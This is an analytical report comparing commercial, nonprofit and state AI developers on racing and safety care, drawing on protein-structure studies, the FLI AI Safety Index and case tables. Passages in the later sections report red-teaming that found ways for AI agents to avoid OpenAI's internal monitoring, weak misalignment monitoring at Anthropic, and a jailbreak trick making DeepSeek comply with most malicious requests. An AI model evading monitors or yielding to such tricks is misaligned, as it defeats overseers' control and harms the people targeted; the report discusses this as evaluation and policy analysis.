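| Quality | An index of the detail in the data, the model's fit to them and the number of implausible angles between atoms | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

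The quality measures are unusually objective because the database calculates or checks them itself. The speed measure is weaker because it leaves out the time spent growing crystals.

Differences in how hard proteins are to solve seem to explain little of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts quality, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. Important projects were also about half a standard deviation worse than others led by the same scientist, so the gap doesn't seem to arise just because careless scientists prefer famous proteins.

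### Scientists with less need to be first

Structural genomics groups are the most useful comparison. Governments funded them to solve a wide variety of protein structures and make the results available. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the study, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less to gain from being first.

The genomics groups and the other scientists produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the difference in quality grew with a protein's importance. The genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins, while the other scientists hurried. Competition shortened the other scientists' work on important proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations, relative to the genomics groups.

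The genomics groups were also faster overall, by more than a year on average, partly because they rarely wrote papers. If we judged by speed alone, they would look more hurried.

The comparison is imperfect because the genomics groups chose smaller and less studied proteins. Their own work was also somewhat worse on more important proteins. They may have cared a little about being first, or important proteins may be harder in ways that Hill and Stein could not measure. Some of the other scientists worked in industry, so not all were free of commercial pressure.

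A survey experiment helps with some of these doubts. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told each of them at random that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was 3.4% lower. Researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, gave broadly similar answers. Only about a tenth of the structural biologists contacted replied, and people may not behave as they say they will. Still, unlike the AI race experiment with a cash prize, the survey varied only the likelihood of a rival.

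Together, the database and the survey are strong evidence that competition for credit can make people less careful even when there are no shareholders. They also suggest that different rewards can reduce the damage. Some journals now promise to treat a paper fairly even if a rival has just published the same result. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* describes a mathematical model in which this protection led scientists to run larger and more reliable studies.

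Early structural biologists had a stronger rule. Once a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it solve the structure without competing. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, as we would expect if restraint depends on there being enough problems for everyone.

### From careless papers to dangerous AI

A poor protein structure can delay drug design, but another team can solve the protein again. Hill and Stein found that later structures closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair an AI catastrophe this way, so a similar loss of care could be unacceptable in AI.

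The comparison may also exaggerate how careless AI researchers would be. A biologist who rushes keeps most of the credit, while other people have to repeat the work. An AI developer would share the harm from a catastrophe, which can be enough to make them hold back when the risk is high, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a developer who thinks the risk is tiny could still skip checks to win credit, as the biologist does.

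Most benchmark papers are nowhere near capable of causing a catastrophe, but they could do harm indirectly. For example, a careless paper could make a method for monitoring AI look more reliable than it is, and developers could then adopt it. Other researchers could correct the paper, but they may have little reason to, since they are rewarded more for setting new records. *Position* (2025) proposes that machine-learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track to reward such corrections, and acknowledges that there is little peer-reviewed evidence on critiques of published papers. Structural biologists have a database that automatically checks every structure, whereas a mistake in a machine-learning paper may go unnoticed until someone tries to repeat the work.

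## Are non-commercial developers more careful?

Hill and Stein could measure how carefully biologists worked because the Protein Data Bank checks every structure. Nobody runs a similar check on AI developers, so comparisons of how careful they are depend heavily on what they choose to publish. The most thorough comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a report card on nine companies.

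### How the grading works

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for help with making biological weapons and whether its staff can safely report concerns. It used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It then sent the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

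The experts graded six areas, from current harms to "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Each expert graded only areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4, C is 2 and F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas for an overall score. The table compares the results with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

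| Company | Type | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary company | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
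| xAI | Ordinary company | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Founder-controlled company | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The institute added two indicators and an expert between the editions, so small changes mean little. All nine companies did badly by the experts' standards. The best grade for existential safety was a D+, and six companies failed.

### What each type of developer does

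The institute does not grade charities or state institutes, so the next table adds Ai2 and two state-linked bodies, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII). Their entries are less certain because they rest on what the three have made public, and nobody has surveyed them in the same way. The company entries are current to 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, unless they give a later date.

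| Developer | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests before release | Outside evaluators | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary companies** | | | | |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Weapons, hacking, AI research, deception, manipulation | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Aims to tell governments about serious unmanaged risks |
| Meta | Published | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Promises to update its risk report after a major incident |
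| xAI | Published, but names no decision-maker | A few tests on biology, chemistry, hacking and deception | None named | No commitment found |
| **Public-benefit form or nonprofit parent** | | | | |
| Anthropic | Published; the most detailed | Weapons, hacking, AI research, deception, manipulation | UK AI Security Institute | Has a procedure for telling authorities; publishes cases of misuse |
| OpenAI | Published | Weapons, hacking, AI research, deception | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government institutes | Publishes cases of misuse; no written policy of telling authorities about a model too risky to release |
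| **Founder-controlled** | | | | |
| DeepSeek | None until a policy of December 2026 | None reported for V4 | None known | Must report unlawful content under Chinese law |
| **State-linked** | | | | |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Published with Concordia AI in 2025 | Tests models from many developers | None known | Same law for any public chatbot |
| TII | Promised in 2024; none known | None known | None known | None known |
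| **Nonprofit** | | | | |
| Ai2 | None known | Tests for harmful answers, not dangerous capabilities | None known | None known |

Ai2, the only charity in the table, has among the least evidence of care. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because its models are far less capable than those of the leading companies. TII, a state institute, has less excuse. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it joined other developers in promising to publish safety frameworks, while still advertising its place among the world's best. Mistral and Z.ai, two companies with investors, made the same promise. None of the three had kept it by June 2026, so TII has behaved much like the two companies.

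### Does legal form explain the grades?

The two companies with a public-benefit form average 2.47 in the July scores, and the six ordinary companies average 1.01. This gap seems to support the anti-capitalist account, but the ordinary companies differ from one another by even more, as much as 1.68 points. Google DeepMind is only 0.27 points below OpenAI and 1.36 points above xAI.

The experts also judged whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, which is one of the 37 indicators. Anthropic could cite its Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial stake in the company who will eventually choose most of its board. But this indicator made little difference. Even without the whole governance area, Anthropic would score about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.0.

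Some of the details favour ordinary companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two to publish their whistleblowing policies. But the Future of Life Institute, using survey answers as well as public documents, scored Anthropic's policy 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4, so the public-benefit companies did not clearly protect their staff better. Meta said that outside testers finished their work on its latest model before most of its staff began using it, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished afterwards.

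Public-benefit status can also be easy to drop. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

Even the small lead that Anthropic and OpenAI have over Google DeepMind may not come from their legal form. People who worry about dangerous AI are more likely to choose such a form, and they might have run an ordinary company just as carefully.

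### Who kept their pledge to pause?

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, but in February 2026 it changed its policy so that whether it would consider a pause depended partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that these voluntary commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

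The companies wrote their rivals' behaviour into their own safety rules, which is better evidence of racing than any of the grades. Both public-benefit and ordinary companies did this, as the multipolar-trap account would predict. A defender of the anti-capitalist account could answer that Anthropic and OpenAI have investors too.

Even with the weaker pledges, both OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed training runs. One of the experts, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, welcomed the companies' recent talk of coordinating a pause but said they were still not telling people how urgent the risk was.

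### Testing Chinese models from outside

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported on the center's first tests of DeepSeek in 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

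DeepSeek's own tests had more favorable results. In its 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature*, the company described the model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with an additional filter. The filter protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, and some of its tests reflect this. For example, CAISI (2025) scored models on how closely their answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A high score is a reason to distrust a model on politics, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the developer looked for catastrophic risks.

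In May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which covered capability and cost but not safeguards. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was about eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did worst. If a developer's choice of tests can make a model look six months more advanced, the developer's choice of safety tests deserves similar caution.

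The most ambitious Chinese work on catastrophic risk has come from a state-backed body. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that society should not accept.

The laboratory then tested models from many developers in seven areas, including hacking, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

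DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all got an F for risk assessment, so in this case the laboratory, which has no shareholders, seems to have taken more care than these companies. But it had less to lose, since its income does not depend on selling a leading chatbot. The framework is also advice for the whole field, and the laboratory would have given stronger evidence of care by delaying one of its own models because of it.

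### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside evaluators see only what a company shows them. In autumn 2026, two companies gave some of them much more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

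In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's reports show that good disclosure does not guarantee safety. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

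Two days later METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all, though it has since started to.

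These two companies have the highest grades, and it took people with deep access to find their problems. Nobody has inspected xAI or DeepSeek as closely in public, so we can't tell how much worse they are. The July grades also came too early to reflect the break-in at Hugging Face.

Inviting critics in and letting them publish is a kind of openness that can hurt a company, and the first two companies to announce it on this scale are both public-benefit companies. This may be the best evidence that the legal form makes a difference. However, both were facing lawsuits or public alarm about safety that autumn, which gave them other reasons to do it.

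### Other reasons for the differences

A developer with a weak model has less to test for, but this only partly excuses DeepSeek for reporting no dangerous-capability tests of V4. The model solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's difficult hacking tasks, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But CAISI also found that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had tested for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in 2025. Weakness also can't explain the low grade of xAI, which has competed near the frontier for years.

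Whether a company has written rules seems to depend more on regulation than on its legal form. In June 2026, all five companies with published frameworks were American or American-owned, and the four without them were Chinese or French. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while a New York law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. China's compulsory tests mostly concern content, and no binding national rule there covers catastrophic risks. Mistral, the French company, fits this explanation less well because it had no published framework even though the European Union regulates AI more strictly than most jurisdictions. However, the deadlines for complying with the EU's rules on leading models had not yet arrived when the experts gave their grades.

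Governments can also make a company look more careful than it is. The US government made the decision behind OpenAI's cautious launch of GPT-5.6, but someone who judged the company only by that launch might credit its nonprofit parent.

Safety work is also expensive. Having experts test every release for biological weapons risks would take a large share of a small nonprofit's budget. By Kolter's count, OpenAI has about as many people working on safety as Ai2 employs in total. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team had a little over ten technical staff. Profit can therefore fund safety work that a charity cannot afford, even if it also gives a company reasons to hurry.

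Finally, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral, TII and Ai2 all let people download models. They cannot monitor the downloaded copies for misuse, ban the people using them or withdraw them, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. Open-weight developers therefore cannot fully adopt some of the practices that earn Anthropic and OpenAI credit, such as reporting on the accounts they have banned. But a developer that cannot recall a model has more reason to test it before release, as OpenAI did when it postponed gpt-oss, so open weights are a weaker excuse for the empty cells for pre-release tests than for the others.

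### Does the Index reward paperwork?

One objection is that the experts mostly graded documents, and that rich American companies can afford to write more of them. The Future of Life Institute partly concedes this, saying that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered its latest survey took the top five places. xAI, which came fourth after answering the previous survey, did not answer this one and fell to seventh.

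The institute also campaigns against superhuman AI. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute will find them hard to satisfy.

Others suspect that safety talk serves commercial interests. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has argued that large companies exaggerate extreme risks to win regulations that would shut out smaller rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, raises a similar worry about American laboratories that warn of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. A motive to exaggerate would not make these laboratories' tests for biological weapons risks worthless.

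The objection is weakest for current harms, where the experts relied more on benchmark results and known incidents than on companies' plans. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- in this category, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F, even though Meta and xAI had money and American lawyers. The institute also gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, so that they would not assume a company without voluntary pledges faced no rules.

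The objection does hold for risk assessment. DeepSeek may have tested V4 for dangerous capabilities and not published the results, in which case its F reflects secrecy rather than neglect. If it starts publishing such results under its new policy, its grade will probably rise even if its models are no safer than before.

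## How far can these cases test the profit explanation?

Money, regulation and willingness to publish can all affect a developer's safety grade, whatever its legal form. Comparing how much developers race is just as difficult, because charities and state institutes differ from companies in many ways besides having no shareholders, and any of these differences could explain their behavior.

### How profit gets back in

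OpenAI had no shareholders in its charity years, but Google, the rival it most wanted to beat, did. In the race models, a rival's enmity can make even an indifferent team hurry. OpenAI's behaviour therefore shows that a developer can race without shareholders of its own, but not whether developers would have raced if none of them had shareholders.

Developers without shareholders also have to hire staff and buy computing power at market prices. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) counts both among the scarce resources that make it hard to enter the market for leading models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may not care much about profit, but he has to bid for these resources against companies that do. The Chinese financial news service 智通财经 reported in September 2026 that ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers.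 DeepSeek, which had about 300 employees, was advertising 150 new jobs.

Some developers have mixed motives because they have mixed owners. OpenAI capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. That cap was loose, since even the top 1% of American venture capital funds return about 29 times, according to Vipra and Korinek. They concluded that investors were so far from the cap in 2023 that OpenAI still had a profit motive. We should therefore treat OpenAI after March 2019 as a largely commercial developer, even though a nonprofit controlled it.

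### Who ends up among the cases

Founders choose their organization's legal form, and they may already want to win the race when they choose it. Altman proposed OpenAI partly because he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. He and his co-founders might have raced just as hard with an ordinary company. If so, OpenAI's behavior reflects its founders' aims more than its status as a charity.

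Fame also affects which cases we hear about. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence attracted attention with Wu Dao 2.0 because the model was the largest of its time. A university that builds a small model for civil engineers gives journalists much less to write about. Suppose 20 of 100 developers without shareholders race, and half of those 20 become famous, compared with 5% of the other 80. Ten of the 14 famous developers, or 71%, race, although only 20% of the whole group does.

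A lack of money can have the opposite effect and make developers without shareholders seem less inclined to race than they are. EleutherAI's volunteers could not have afforded to keep up with the companies that later published strong open models, so we don't know whether they would have tried if they had had the money.

Governments may have a motive that takes the place of profit. South Korea's frontier programme is evidence that profit is not the only reason to race. But a ministry that fears for its country's future may be under more pressure than a charity would be, so we can't assume that a developer with neither shareholders nor a country to defend would behave in the same way.

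### Can a charity escape capitalism?

Defenders of the anti-capitalist account can accept that charities and states race and still blame capitalism. They can argue that an organisation that has to survive among capitalist firms must compete on the firms' terms, whoever owns it.

Rosa Luxemburg made this argument about workers' co-operatives more than a century ago in *Reform or Revolution*. The workers in a co-operative own the business, so no outside owner can demand a profit. But their competitors make staff work harder, change their hours to suit the market and dismiss them when sales fall. The members have to treat themselves the same way to stay in business. Luxemburg thought this was why co-operatives usually failed, either by becoming ordinary capitalist businesses or by putting the workers' interests first and eventually dissolving.

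OpenAI set up a company when it doubted that donors would pay for its plans, which fits this pattern quite well. Demis Hassabis faced a similar choice at DeepMind, which already had investors. According to ChinaTalk's summary of a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, Google's Larry Page told Hassabis that he could spend the prime of his career gathering resources or use Google's and start the real work immediately. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google but had less control than he expected, and he resigned in August 2026.

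In *Trotskyism after Trotsky*, the Marxist Tony Cliff applied a similar argument to the Soviet Union, which Lovely's reader had offered as a counterexample. Cliff argued that without competition from other countries, Stalin could have divided the country's labour however he liked. In Cliff's view, that competition put the state in the position of a single capitalist firm and forced it to put investment before its people's needs. Consumer goods fell from 67.2% of Soviet output in the late 1920s to 39.0% in 1940. Chris Harman, who defended Cliff's theory, added that competition for markets can give way to military conflict between capitalist states. If he is right, an arms race between governments is also a product of capitalism.

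This is the anti-capitalist side's best reply, because it explains how profit could affect developers that do not seek it. But it also concedes a good deal to the other side, since Luxemburg's co-operative has to do things its members dislike in order to survive, which is almost exactly a multipolar trap. The two sides would then disagree only about whether such traps would be rarer or milder without capitalism.

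### When a theory explains everything

Those who blame a multipolar trap can reply that this argument makes the anti-capitalist account impossible to test, because the account would fit whatever a charity did. If the charity held back, anti-capitalists could say its restraint shows what people do without a profit motive, and if it raced, they could say capitalism forced it to.

Other Marxists have made a similar complaint. The economist Mandel (1990) objected that Cliff based his theory on hypotheses he treated as axioms. One was that market forces governed the Soviet economy through world trade, even though competition inside the country had ended.

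The multipolar-trap account can be stretched just as easily, to cover so many cases that it doesn't explain much about any one of them. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, opens by linking Moloch, a name for such traps, to nuclear arms races, the overuse of shared resources and the AI race.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats the AI race as a failure of coordination, is more careful, setting two conditions for its claim that the race leaves every developer worse off. Catastrophe must be likely and severe enough to outweigh the gains from winning, and developers must take the danger into account. If they ignore it, the paper argues, competition still traps them into duplicating research and bidding against each other for staff. It concludes that "The tragedy persists; only its stakes diminish." That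 may be true of wasted money, but it does not explain why a developer that has hardly thought about catastrophe neglects safety, because competition did not make that developer give up something it valued.

### What would count against each side?

The argument about capitalist surroundings can be tested if it predicts that nonprofits behave more commercially when more of their rivals seek profit. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI developers, but economists have studied American hospitals, which can be nonprofit, for-profit or public. Horwitz and Nichols (2007) pointed out in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* that most research on nonprofits had looked at organisations in isolation from their markets.

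In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz compared more than 30 medical services at for-profit, nonprofit and government city hospitals between 1988 and 2000. The three types specialised in services that differed in profitability, and their differing aims explained this better than their differing access to capital. In *Rural Hospital Ownership*, Horwitz and Nichols (2011) found that rural nonprofits were more likely than for-profit hospitals to offer unprofitable services, and reacted less to changes in a service's profitability. However, nonprofits with more for-profit competitors offered fewer unprofitable services and more of the profitable ones.

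A hospital's own ownership type and that of its rivals therefore both seem to matter. The effect of rivals is less certain, because for-profit hospitals may open where profitable services are already in demand, and nonprofits there would offer those services anyway. Hospitals are also not racing to invent something first.

The claim that profit makes AI developers race harder would be hard to defend if they did not race harder after investors arrived, or if public institutes that competed only with one another raced as hard as companies do. Its supporters would also need to say in advance which developers are sheltered from capitalist competition. One possible rule comes from Luxemburg, who thought co-operatives could survive if they had a guaranteed market, though mostly in small local trades such as food. A state institute with a secure budget and nothing to sell is similarly sheltered.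 If many such institutes skipped safety tests to overtake one another, the capitalist economy around them would be a poor explanation for their racing.

The multipolar-trap account would be much less plausible if nonprofits regularly held back while companies with equally close rivals did not. It would also be much less plausible if developers often paused alone for longer than their lead and kept their staff, funding and influence. A developer that pauses for less time than its lead keeps its place anyway. OpenAI's brief, partial pause in August 2026 is only slight evidence against the account.

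### One developer before and after

Following one developer through a change in funding avoids some of the confounds, because its country, its founders and many of its staff stay the same. OpenAI provides a small test. It took on investors a month after withholding GPT-2 and still kept to its plan to release the model gradually. The investors evidently did not make it abandon this precaution straight away, though they probably lost little by waiting.

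A longer comparison is harder to interpret. If OpenAI raced harder after 2019, the cause might be its investors, its stronger rivals or the ambition that had made it seek investors.

DeepSeek may become a better test because Liang kept control when he took outside money in June 2026. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior managers told potential investors they would put groundbreaking research before short-term commercialisation. Researchers can check whether DeepSeek keeps that priority after it goes public.

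To isolate the effect of investors on DeepSeek's pace, researchers would need to compare it with similar developers whose funding had not changed. Suppose DeepSeek's average gap between models fell from ten weeks to six after a listing, while the gap at the other developers fell from ten to eight. Two weeks of DeepSeek's four-week drop would match the industry trend, so investors could account for at most the other two. Even that would be uncertain, because DeepSeek is hiring so many people that it might release models faster without cutting corners. Its launches also affect its rivals' plans, so the comparison group would not be independent.

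### Similar developers, different rewards

Researchers could also compare developers that do similar work but gain different amounts from coming first, as Hill and Stein did with structural biologists. The closest pair in AI is probably Falcon and Apertus, whose developers had broadly similar computing budgets but different aims. But the two teams worked in different countries two years apart, and each had some influence over its aims.

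A government could run a fairer test by randomly assigning teams to guaranteed or competitive funding, so that ambitious teams couldn't choose to compete. It might fund five teams, guarantee two of them money for three years and make the other three compete to avoid elimination. Outside examiners would then record how thoroughly each team tested its models before release.

Five teams would still be too few for a firm answer. There are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so even if both secure teams tested more thoroughly than the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten. Economists can study hospitals this way more easily because there are so many. The experiment would also show only the effect of having to compete for money, which is not quite the same as having shareholders.

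### Following one decision through documents

Internal documents can show why a developer made a particular decision, even when there is nothing to compare it with. The dates and wording matter most. For example, OpenAI raised its pay a day after Altman heard about DeepMind's counteroffers. This timing is much better evidence that OpenAI was responding to a rival than the size of the salaries is.

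A document is stronger evidence for an explanation if it would be unlikely to exist were the explanation wrong. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a company chose a launch date because of a rival. If it did, there is a 60% chance that someone gave this reason in an email. If it did not, the chance is 10%. Finding such an email would raise the probability that the company was responding to a rival to about 86%, while searching and finding none would lower it only to about 31%.

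Lawyers publish the lines that help their side, which weakens this evidence. If their selection made an innocent company's emails look suspicious 30% of the time instead of 10%, finding suspicious emails would raise the probability only to 67%. Staff may also give a respectable reason in writing, such as the mission, when they are thinking about their shares.

OpenAI's safety committee requested two model delays, and the records of those delays would be especially useful. We would suspect commercial pressure if managers had objected that customers would leave, and rivalry over the technology itself if they had objected that Google would reach AGI first, though an executive could easily have both motives.

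### The cases side by side

In the table, "other prizes" are rewards other than returns for owners, and "outside restraint" is anything outsiders could use to limit or delay the work. The last column includes only precautions that a developer gave up because of a rival.

| Case | Shareholder profit | Profit-driven rivals | Other prizes | Outside restraint | Racing observed | Care reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
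| OpenAI as a charity, 2015–2019 | None, though some founders later hoped for it | Yes | Control of AGI | Little | Yes, in pay and computing plans | No evidence |
| DeepSeek until June 2026 | Little pressure | Yes | AGI, China's standing | Filing rules, chip controls | Weak signs | Unclear |
| Chinese cities | None | No, other cities | Growth, promotion | Central government | Probably, in subsidies | Unclear |
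| DARPA's Strategic Computing | None, but contractors had it | Some, in Japan | Budgets, military strength | Congress | Mostly in funding | No evidence |
| Abu Dhabi's Falcon | None | Yes | National standing | None known | Competed for rank; haste unproven | Unclear |
| Apertus | None | Yes, but it did not chase them | Openness, many languages | EU law | No | No evidence |
| South Korea's frontier programme | None for the ministry, but companies take part | Yes | National power | Parliament | Yes, in spending | Too early to tell |
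| EleutherAI | None | Yes | Access, credit | Lack of computing power | Little | No evidence |
| Structural biologists | None for most | Few | Credit | Automatic checks | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek was one of the hardest cases to classify. Liang could legally have taken profits, so "none" would be wrong in the table's first column, but no outside investor was pressing him for a return. China's standing belongs among the prizes because, according to ChinaTalk, Liang used phrases like "historic mission" when telling investors how China would overcome its dependence on foreign hardware.

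DeepSeek is rated "weak signs" rather than "yes" because it showed only one of the five signs of racing, and that one was modest: Liang wanted to shorten DeepSeek's lag behind the United States. DeepSeek did not visibly rush a release to answer a rival, and Liang would buy chips only at a reasonable price. There is no record of DeepSeek shortening a safety test, or of Liang saying that he could not pause because others would carry on.

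Whether DeepSeek took less care in order to launch sooner is harder to judge, because we don't know why it reported no tests of V4 for dangerous capabilities. If an internal message showed that DeepSeek skipped a test to launch before Alibaba, the answer would change from "unclear" to "yes", and the evidence of racing would also be much stronger.
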